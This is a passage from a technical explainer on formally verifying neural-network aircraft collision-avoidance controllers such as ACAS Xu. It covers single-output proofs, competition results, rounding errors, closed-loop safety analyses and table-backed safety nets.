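Now ask whether *y* is always below 1.2. The same steps lead to *x* = 1.2, but this makes *b*₂ equal to 0.2 while *f*₂ is still zero. Repairing neuron 2 lowers *y* to 0.8. Raising *f*₁ to compensate and repairing neuron 1 moves *x* to 1.6, which breaks neuron 2 again. The next round moves *x* to 2.4, and the one after that would need *x* = 4, which is outside the range. The repairs are getting nowhere, so it is time to split on neuron 2:

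- **Neuron 2 is inactive.** Then *x* ≤ 1 and *f*₂ = 0, so *y* = *f*₁. Since *b*₁ is at most 1, so is *f*₁, and *y* cannot reach 1.2.
- **Neuron 2 is active.** Then *x* ≥ 1, so neuron 1 must be active too. The output is *y* = *x* − 2(*x* − 1) = 2 − *x*, which is at most 1.

Neither case has a solution, so *y* is below 1.2 for every input in the range. Splitting on one neuron was enough, so the proof checked two cases instead of all four possible patterns of the two neurons.

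### What the 2017 proofs found

Katz and colleagues applied properties 1 to 4 to most or all of the networks, and each of the other properties to just one. The hours below are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC's score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, unfinished on 4 | 109.6 |
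| 2 | Same encounters: COC never scores highest | 36 | Violated on 35, held on 1 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Close intruder, head-on: COC never scores lowest | 42 | Held on all | 7.8 |
| 4 | Close, slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: COC never scores lowest | 42 | Held on all | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: COC | 1 | Held | 50.1 |
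| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": COC or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Held | 27.7 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: COC | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

The total is about 244 hours, or ten days. Lazy splitting largely worked as intended, since even the deepest search went through only 69 nested splits out of a possible 300. But one property on one small network could still take two days.

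A counterexample to property 2 shows that, in at least one encounter with a distant intruder, the network ranks COC last and so advises an unnecessary turn. The verdict is the same whether this happens in one small part of the region or in most of it.

### From days to under two minutes

The same networks became a standard test for newer verifiers. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these tools every year since 2020. The organizers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Their ACAS Xu test applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six properties to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Each tool has 116 seconds per instance, so the whole set fits into six hours.

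Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved every instance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) also report three such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, but only one tool was in both groups.

| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
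|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 186 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183, and one penalty |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |

As far as the tools can now establish, the properties hold in 139 instances and are violated in 47. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and now takes the leading tools less than 116 seconds, which is at least 1,500 times faster. Some of that speedup comes from hardware, since the three winners in 2026 ran on machines with a graphics processor.

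The best tools now mostly calculate bounds on the output instead of searching for a solution to the constraints. In the two-neuron network, a crude calculation puts *f*₁ between 0 and 3 and *f*₂ between 0 and 2, so *y* might be as high as 3. But *y* could only reach 3 if *f*₁ were 3 and *f*₂ were 0, which is impossible because *f*₂ is 2 whenever *f*₁ is 3. Tools such as α,β-CROWN get tighter bounds by expressing each neuron's limits as linear functions of earlier values, which preserves part of the connection between neurons. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem and tries again on each part. In the example, splitting the range at *x* = 1 shows that *y* never exceeds 1, because *y* is either 0 or *x* below the split and 2 − *x* above it. A graphics processor can work on thousands of such parts at once, and splitting the input region is practical for the ACAS Xu networks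 because they have only five inputs.

About half of the test is now easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that Kaulen entered in 2026, solved 92 of the 186 instances. It looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then calculates bounds once without dividing the problem.

### Rounding errors

A verifier's answer depends on the correctness of its code and arithmetic. The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round their results. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in double precision gives 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on which two numbers are added first. Each neuron in a hidden layer after the first adds 50 products, and different processors may add them in different orders. When two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding can change which is lower.

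Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) reported in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples on two of these networks that were safe. The count of 35 violations of property 2 may therefore be slightly too high.

False counterexamples are the less dangerous kind of error, because anyone can run the input through the network and check the output. However, in the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another. The organizers had considered accepting counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking a property, but then one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the version with the tolerance.

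Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it shows an exact violation when computed with fixed software versions. A near miss of up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points. The stricter rule may be why NeuralSAT dropped from 186 to 183, since all three instances it missed were violations. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference computation also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they hold for the network in exact arithmetic.

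### Checking the verifier

A wrong "holds" result is harder to catch because it comes with no input to test. The competition exposes one mainly when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ACAS Xu instances in 2026, five tools each proved the same 139 properties, and nobody produced a valid counterexample to any of them. This is good evidence that the properties hold, though several of the tools use similar methods and might share a mistake.

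The scores alone do not show whether a tool proved its answers or guessed well. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches for extreme outputs, correctly answered 157 of that year's 186 instances and received no penalty. Sarthak Das, who wrote it, states that its "holds" answers are unsound because the search may miss an extreme output. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall, received a penalty on another set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It had no incorrect results in the main track, but that does not prove its code is correct.

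A more direct remedy is for the verifier to output a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method for verifiers that, like Reluplex, combine linear constraints with case splits. The certificate is a tree that follows the splits. Each branch ends in a contradiction between linear constraints, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of the constraints shows it. The verifier records the weights, so the checker needs only multiplication and addition to confirm the contradiction.

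For the claim that *y* is always below 1.2, the tree has one split and two ends:

- With neuron 2 active, the equations give *x* + *y* = 2. But *x* ≥ 1 and *y* ≥ 1.2 add up to *x* + *y* ≥ 2.2.
- With neuron 2 inactive, *y* = *f*₁. The certificate also needs a small lemma that *f*₁ is at most 1 because *b*₁ is, and this contradicts *y* ≥ 1.2.

The checker confirms that the split covers every case, that each lemma follows from the ReLU rule, and that both sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the proof, so a correct checker will reject a false claim even if a bug in the search produced it. KeYmaera X's small core provides the same protection.

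Certificates can become very large because the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and verifiers record lemmas before it is clear which ones the proof will need. In the example, a verifier might also have recorded that *f*₁ ≤ 3 and *f*₂ ≤ 2, which neither contradiction uses. Isac and colleagues work backward from each contradiction to the lemmas it relies on, then to the lemmas behind those, and delete the rest. They also look for contradictions that depend on fewer lemmas. Across their benchmarks, the best version made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

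VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal. A certificate would apply to the network in exact arithmetic, so it would not cover rounding errors in an aircraft's computer.

### Nothing about a collision

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each restricts the output for a set of inputs but not the motion that follows. They also treat the inputs as exact and every input in the region as equally important. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, relax the last assumption by supposing that the inputs follow a normal distribution, as sensor noise might. They divide the input space into boxes. If a property provably holds in boxes containing 95% of the probability and provably fails in boxes containing 3%, then the chance that it holds is between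 95% and 97%. ACAS Xu is one of their test cases. Such a figure would distinguish a rare violation of property 2 from a common one, but it still describes only a single output at a single moment.

Property 3 shows how little a proof about a network's outputs can establish about safety. The aircraft start at most 1,800 ft apart and close at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they come within 500 ft of each other horizontally in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 12 ft sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they have an NMAC whatever the network outputs. The property still holds as long as the network advises a turn in either direction. To find out whether a network's advice leads to a collision, researchers had to also model the aircraft's motion and follow whole encounters, some of which ended in a collision.

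## Verifying the networks over a whole encounter

A closed-loop proof has to cover a cycle. The network's advisory changes the ownship's motion, the motion changes the distances and angles that the network receives a second later, and those inputs determine the next advisory. A one-minute encounter involves 60 decisions. With five possible advisories at each step, there are about 10⁴² possible sequences, and a proof has to establish which of them the networks can produce and where each one leads.

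Simulating one encounter is easy, but a proof has to start from a whole set of them, which may receive different advisories and then spread out. Verifiers usually enclose all the possible states in simple shapes, such as boxes. These shapes are an over-approximation because they can also contain states that no flight reaches. Each second's calculation starts from the previous second's shapes, so the error builds up.

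Suppose a level intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. The network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downward at exactly 12.2 ft/s². After one second, the intruder is 204.1 to 216.1 ft above. If the verifier stores states in blocks of 10 ft by 2 ft/s, it must keep every block this range touches, which widens the range to 200 to 220 ft. After another second of the same maneuver, the verifier's range is 24 ft wide, while the true range is only 14 ft wide.

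Starting from a small set can limit this growth. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analyzed ten individual encounters with the ACAS Xu prototype networks, such as a head-on approach and a tail chase. But when they made both of the ownship's horizontal coordinates uncertain in one tail chase, the sets split so many times that the computer ran out of memory.

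### Following cells forward

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) covered every encounter within a simplified model. Some ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems inspired by early versions. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Each has its own score table and small networks that approximate the table.

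For the VerticalCAS proof, the intruder flies level. Nine networks, one for each previous advisory, take three inputs: the intruder's relative height, the ownship's vertical speed, and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The analysis works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into 653,600 cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft are close in height.
2. For each cell, find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it. A network verifier called ReluVal does this by bounding the outputs.
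3. Mark all cells with τ = 40 seconds as reachable, since the system begins issuing advisories at that point.
4. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible in it, calculate the range of states one second later, and mark every cell that this range touches.
5. Also mark the cells at the greatest heights above and below, because an intruder could enter from there later.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until an NMAC cell is reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

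If the set stops changing without including an NMAC, the proof covers encounters of any length, because another second of flight leads only to cells already in the set. This matters because an intruder flying alongside the ownship could stay within 500 ft horizontally for a long time. The set stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero. Finding the possible advisories took more than 52 million queries to ReluVal but only 5.54 hours of processor time.

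The result depends on how precisely the pilot flies. In the tightest model, the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s² after an ordinary climb or descend advisory and 13.4 ft/s² after a strengthened one. With COC, the pilot may accelerate at up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened all these limits by the same amount:

| Limits widened by (ft/s²) | Minimum vertical separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Proved safe |
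|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

With the limits widened by 5 ft/s², a pilot can respond to an ordinary climb advisory with anything from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², a wider range than the designers assumed when they calculated the table. With the limits widened by 6 ft/s², the analysis can no longer rule out an NMAC, though one may still be impossible, because the state with only 12 ft of separation may exist only in the over-approximation.

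### Repairing the controller

Julian and Kochenderfer modeled a three-second pilot delay by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the past three seconds. Many NMAC states then became reachable, even with the tightest acceleration limits. If the intruder is slightly higher, the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs through the intruder's altitude, and the network then advises a climb. The pilot now begins the descent advised earlier, which contradicts the current advisory.

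The repair was a rule outside the network that keeps the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse its advice a second time. Under this rule, no NMAC was reachable with the three-second delay. ACAS X could implement such a rule as one of its online scores.

Verifying turn advisories was harder. The 40 HorizontalCAS networks required 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, even though the team fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. If the ownship turns exactly as advised and the intruder flies straight, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart once τ reaches zero. But slightly relaxing the turn rates made an NMAC reachable.

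Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the penalty for issuing an advisory, recalculated the table and trained new networks. The new networks keep the aircraft farther apart but alert pilots more often. The proof now succeeded even when turn rates, including the intruder's, differed from their assumed values by up to 0.2° per second.

Two other attempts at verification failed. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, over-approximation let the intruder in the analysis move closer than a real one could, until it reached the NMAC zone. When the sensors could misjudge position by up to 5% of the distance, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the analysis could not exclude a controller that switched between them until the aircraft met.

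### Bounding the probability of a near miss

A yes-or-no analysis does not distinguish an NMAC that requires one mistake from one that requires 40 improbable mistakes in a row. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC. Sydney Katz is not the Katz who led the Reluplex work. The team used networks based on VerticalCAS and included the intruder's vertical speed.

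In the model, each second the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upward at g/8, accelerate downward at g/8, or not accelerate. The ownship's pilot responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. For example, after the advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", the ownship accelerates upward at g/3 with probability 0.5, upward at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downward at g/3 with probability 0.2.

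The method again uses cells. It gives NMAC cells a probability of 1 and works backward from them, much like the calculation that produces a score table. For each cell, it pessimistically assumes that the network gives the most dangerous advisory it could give anywhere in that cell, and that each outcome leads to the most dangerous cell it could reach.

Suppose the three accelerations after a climb advisory lead to cells whose worst limits are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10. Ignoring the intruder's acceleration for simplicity, the limit for the climb is

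0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.033.

If the network might also output COC somewhere in the same cell, and the limit for COC is 0.05, the cell's limit is 0.05.

With large cells, these choices make the result useless. In a test with the intruder descending at 90 ft/s, 340,000 cells gave a limit of 1, which any controller satisfies. Splitting the cells where the next states had very different probabilities lowered the limit to 0.0305 and raised the number of cells to 8.9 million.

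For the full model, the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The worst starting state has both aircraft descending rapidly, with the intruder about 660 ft lower. When both aircraft start in level flight, the upper bound is 0.0473.

These limits apply to the worst starting states and to a pilot who often accelerates the wrong way, so they do not estimate collision risk in real traffic. In the cases that Katz and colleagues compared, the probabilities were only slightly lower for the original table than for the networks, which suggests that much of the remaining risk comes from the model of the pilot and intruder.

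### Searching backward from a collision

The forward method can prove safety, but it is poor at proving that a system is unsafe, because a reachable NMAC cell may not correspond to any real flight. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backward instead, studying the 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks that Reluplex had checked.

The analysis assumes conditions that favor the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as it receives an advisory, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. The intruder flies straight, as does the ownship when the advisory is COC. The aircraft start more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

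To make the number of inputs finite, Bak and Tran quantized the state: before the network runs, the system rounds position, speed and heading to fixed steps. The rounded system then behaves like a large lookup table, so the analysis only has to run the networks and never has to reason about their neurons. The search has five steps:

1. Divide all possible NMAC states into small sets. With steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 of them.
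2. Take one set and the advisory that led to it, and calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. The equations for a fixed turn rate can be run backward exactly.
3. Run the networks on each rounded state in this earlier set, and keep the states where a network would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to this set. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC.
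5. Simulate that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the NMAC disappears, use smaller steps and search again.

The last step separates real failures from effects of the rounding. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found an NMAC with the original networks in less than a minute.

### A turn into the intruder's path

In one of these encounters, the aircraft are at the same altitude and start 61,462 ft apart. The ownship is flying at 114 ft/s (68 knots) and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s (652 knots). The intruder approaches from behind and to the left, on a course 17° to the right of the ownship's.

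It would have crossed behind the ownship and passed safely on the right. From the starting positions and speeds, the closest approach would have been about 4,260 ft if the ownship had flown straight. Instead, the networks turned it to the right:

| Time (s) | Advisory | Ownship has turned right by | Distance (ft) | Distance without turning (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | COC | 0° | 61,462 | 61,462 |
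| 7 | Weak right | 0° | 54,540 | 54,540 |
| 30 | Weak right | 34.5° | 31,859 | 31,852 |
| 54 | Strong right | 70.5° | 7,604 | 8,857 |
| 58 | Weak right | 82.5° | 3,418 | 5,707 |
| 60 | Strong right | 85.5° | 1,299 | 4,629 |
| 61 | Strong right | 88.5° | 254 | 4,336 |

The networks never reverse the turn, so the ownship keeps turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, and into the intruder's path. The proofs about single outputs do not rule this out, because none of the ten properties covers where a turn leads a minute later.

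Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of collision risk can hide such cases. It compares the number of NMACs with and without the system across many simulations, so a system can score well while causing NMACs that would not otherwise have happened.

Their other examples have different causes:

- **The system starts too late.** With the ownship at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s, the networks order a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still have an NMAC. A longer range might prevent this.
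- **The bearing jumps.** An intruder directly behind the ownship can have a bearing of −180° or 180°. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. When the intruder crosses this line in one encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.
- **The turn lasts too long.** With the ownship at 964 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s, the NMAC looks avoidable if the networks had stopped advising a right turn in the final seconds.

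### How common the failures are

Random simulation finds these failures only occasionally. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 NMACs, nearly all with a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. In 150 million of these simulations, no NMAC involved an ownship faster than about 452 ft/s, but the backward search found one with an ownship flying at 882 ft/s.

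They also looked for speeds at which the system is safe. With the ownship's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, they proved the quantized system safe against intruders of any speed up to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the search again found an NMAC with the original networks.

The positive result has two limits. It applies only to the system that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft would have to include the rounding step. The analysis also checks for an NMAC only once a second. Between checks, two aircraft that each fly at 1,200 ft/s can close by 2,400 ft, enough to cross the 1,000-ft width of the NMAC zone. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

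*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into eight test cases for other verifiers. The easiest varies only the intruder's starting position, while the hardest, T8, also varies both aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading. Each case can use either a simple model of turning aircraft or a detailed F-16 model with 16 variables per aircraft.

About 8 in every million random T8 encounters ended in an NMAC when simple aircraft flew at the same altitude and the intruder flew straight. When the intruder made a constant turn, the rate rose to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn. Sheikhi and Bak judged in 2023 that existing tools could not fully verify T8.

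### Using the dL proof to check one output at a time

Both searches follow the aircraft's motion second by second. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this by using the safe regions that Jeannin's team had already proved correct in dL. Its method is VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes), where an envelope is a set of permitted decisions that has been proved safe.

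The original theorem permits any new advisory whose safe region contains the current encounter. VerSAILLE replaces that free choice with a neural network and asks whether the network ever makes a choice the theorem would not permit. In the collision avoidance case, the condition is:

*If the encounter is in the safe region of the previous advisory, it must also be in the safe region of the network's new advisory.*

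If this holds for every input, every advisory from the network passes the theorem's test. The induction in the dL proof then applies to the network, so the guarantee has no time limit. The verifier does not have to calculate the aircraft's motion, because the dL proof already covers it.

Take the earlier CL1500 case, in which the ownship is descending at 1,500 ft/min toward a level intruder at the same altitude. CL1500 is the previous advisory, and the aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 12 seconds. The encounter is in the safe region of CL1500, so the network's next answer has to meet the condition:

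| New advisory | Least vigorous compliant flight | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 145 ft above the intruder after 12 s, still climbing | Yes |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | 300 ft below after 12 s, still descending | Yes |
| Do not descend | Levels off 39 ft below | No |
| Do not climb | Levels off at the intruder's altitude | No |

A "Do not descend" advisory fails the condition even if the network would issue a climb advisory a few seconds later, because the condition uses safe regions rather than safeable ones.

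An existing technique, ModelPlex, derives the formula for permitted decisions from the dL program. Teuber and colleagues proved the reduction for many types of network, but their software handles only networks with ReLU neurons.

### Handling curved boundaries

The safe regions have parabolic edges, so their formulas contain squares and products of variables. Network verifiers accept only a simple list of linear constraints. The formulas for the vertical networks combine up to 112 different comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". In one case, listing every combination separately could have produced 39 trillion queries.

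Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to deal with both problems. It encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the input space into non-overlapping pieces, so the verifier examines each only once. This reduced the 39 trillion possible queries to about 19,000. An existing verifier, nnenum, then searches each piece for inputs that might violate the condition.

Straight lines alone would produce false alarms. Consider a network with one neuron and the output

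*y* = 0.3 + 1.4 · max(*x* − 0.5, 0),

where *x* is between 0 and 1. The rule is that *y* must be at least *x*². A straight line that is never below the curve *x*² in this range is *x* itself, so the linear check asks whether *y* is at least *x*. At *x* = 0.5, *y* is only 0.3, so the check reports a possible violation.

Mosaic then returns to the exact rule. It finds the region around the suspicious input where the same neurons are active, because the network is linear there. For *x* up to 0.5, *y* is 0.3 and *x*² is at most 0.25, so the rule holds. Above 0.5, *y* is 1.4*x* − 0.4. The difference *y* − *x*² is then (*x* − 0.4)(1 − *x*), which is never negative, so the rule holds there too and the alarm was false.

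In the real analysis, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic performs this last check. It only has to handle the network's few inputs, because within each region a linear formula replaces all the neurons. The combined method is complete, meaning it reports a violation exactly when one exists, assuming the software is correct.

### Which vertical networks passed

Teuber and colleagues tested eight vertical networks by Julian and Kochenderfer, one for each previous advisory except COC. Each has 270 hidden neurons, more than twice as many as the networks in the 2019 reachability proof. In the tests, the intruder flies level, the ownship's vertical speed is at most 100 ft/s, and τ is between 6 and 40 seconds. The researchers excluded cases where the network outputs COC.

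| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
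| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The whole analysis took about 28 hours on a single computer. Most of that time was spent listing every region with a violation. Engineers could use this list to retrain the networks or decide when a backup controller should take over. The analysis found the first violation within 1.4 hours for every unsafe network, and within three minutes for one. The number of regions does not show how much of the input space is unsafe, because the regions vary in size.

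Without the exact arithmetic check, the "do not climb" network would have failed because of false alarms from the straight-line approximations.

In one violation, the pilot is already under an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then switches to an advisory to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and the aircraft have an NMAC six seconds later. The climb advisory was provably safe, so repeating it would have avoided the NMAC in the model.

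The two safe verdicts cover only part of the controller. Each network handles one previous advisory, so when the advisory changes, a different network chooses the next one. The induction argument for the whole system would need every network to pass and would have to cover COC. In a less thorough test with climbing and descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues also found violations by the two networks that had passed.

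### Why the verdicts differ

These studies do not contradict each other, because each verdict applies to particular networks and a particular model:

| Study | Networks | Intruder | Starting states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, vertical | 9 VerticalCAS | Level | All states 40 s before loss of horizontal separation, plus later arrivals from far above or below | Safe within limits on the pilot's acceleration |
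| Julian and Kochenderfer, turns | 40 HorizontalCAS | 185 ft/s, straight | All states 80 s before loss of vertical separation, plus later arrivals at the edge of sensing range | Safe with exact turns |
| Bak and Tran | 45 ACAS Xu prototypes | 0 to 1,200 ft/s, straight | Beyond the system's range | Unsafe |
| Teuber and colleagues | 8 larger vertical networks | Level | Every state in the previous advisory's safe region | 2 safe, 6 unsafe |

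For turns, speed probably explains much of the difference. HorizontalCAS always has a slightly faster ownship, while most of the ACAS Xu failures involve an intruder that is many times faster. Bak and Tran tested this by fixing the prototype networks' speeds at the HorizontalCAS values of 200 and 185 ft/s. They proved the quantized system safe at those speeds, and the proof took 61 seconds.

The vertical studies cover different sets of states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed only states that could arise under their networks' control, starting either from an encounter at τ = 40 seconds or from an intruder that appeared later about 3,000 ft above or below. Teuber and colleagues tested every state in a safe region, including some that might never arise under the networks' control. A network can therefore fail their test because of a state that Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis would never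 reach.

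## Checking a compressed controller against the original table

The proofs about neural networks so far used requirements that researchers wrote themselves, such as Reluplex's ten properties or the absence of an NMAC. A simpler requirement is that a compressed controller's advice must agree with the table it replaces.

Checking a controller against the original table suits certification because the table is already part of the approved design. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treat the tables in the ACAS Xu standard as the requirement. They object that the ten properties checked with Reluplex have no explicit link to that standard and are not enough to certify a system. A manufacturer that proves its controller agrees with the table does not have to argue again that the advice is good. If the agreement is exact, every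 simulation result for the table also applies to its replacement.

But agreement with the table cannot show that the table is right. A perfect copy of the ACAS Xa table would contain every counterexample that Jeannin's team found in the original.

### How a safety net works

Damour and colleagues combined neural networks with a small part of the original table, which they call a safety net. Engineers do the first five steps in advance, and the aircraft does the last one in flight:

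1. **Divide the input space into boxes.** The table's cut-points form the corners.
2. **List the permitted advisories.** These are the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
3. **Bound the network's outputs.** A fast tool called DeepPoly calculates limits on each score throughout the box. If only permitted advisories could have the best score, the box passes.
4. **Search the undecided boxes.** DeepPoly's limits can be too loose, so slower, exact tools (Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet) look for a point where the network gives an advisory that is not permitted.
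5. **Store the boxes that fail**, along with the table's entries for them.
6. **Check the box before answering.** If the current encounter is in a stored box, the system uses the table. Otherwise it uses the network.

Suppose the table advises "strong left" at three corners of a box and "weak left" at the fourth. The network advises whichever action has the lowest score. DeepPoly calculates that the network's score for strong left is at most 35 and its score for weak right is at least 33. Weak right might therefore have the lowest score somewhere in the box, so Reluplex searches for such a point. If it finds one, the box goes into the safety net. If no such point exists, the network can handle the box.

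The network's advice has to be consistent with the table's advice at the corners of the box, but it doesn't have to match the table at every point. In this box, the network could advise a strong left turn very close to the corner where the table advises a weak one. The table gave a single advisory in 87% of the boxes that Damour and colleagues checked, so this freedom is uncommon.

### The first safety net

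The 2021 paper introduced the design for horizontal advisories. Damour and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the whole table. Machine learning engineers normally hold back some data to test a network on new cases, but this table contains every case the network has to reproduce.

The table's grid produces about 36.8 million boxes even when τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, is fixed at zero. Fixing the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s reduced the number to 304,000. For each type of network, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and the exact tools took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it could not decide. At that rate, covering all speeds would take eight to ten months on the same hardware.

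Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case. However, most of the random NMACs that Bak and Tran later found in the prototype networks involved a slow ownship and a very fast intruder, a combination this check leaves out.

### Adding climbs and descents

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) extended the design to vertical advisories and built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer verified in 2019. They ran each network at every cut-point and stored the points where it gave the wrong advisory, rather than proving agreement over boxes.

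| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Cut-points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share answered from the table | 0.35% | 2.23% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A less accurate network needs more stored entries but does not make the combined system less correct, so Christensen and colleagues could choose the networks purely to save space. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the horizontal networks have trouble where the bearing jumps from 180° to −180°. Bak and Tran suspected the same problem in one of the collisions they found.

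The correctness guarantee holds only at the cut-points. In flight, the safety net rounds each encounter to the nearest cut-point, whereas the original software averages the scores of several. HorizontalCAS's bearing cut-points are 9° apart, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5°, or nearly 2,000 ft sideways for an intruder 25,000 ft away. The safety net can therefore disagree with the original software between cut-points, even though it matches every entry in the table. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for those encounters to future work.

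Their figures for memory savings also need care, because they compare the totals with the 4 GiB (about 4,100 MiB) needed for a table-based ACAS X, while HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS have much smaller tables. By that comparison, the horizontal safety net is almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. The new networks also learn only which advisory is best, not the scores. A plain list of the best advisories, with one byte per cut-point, would take 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS, which is less than the safety net in each case.

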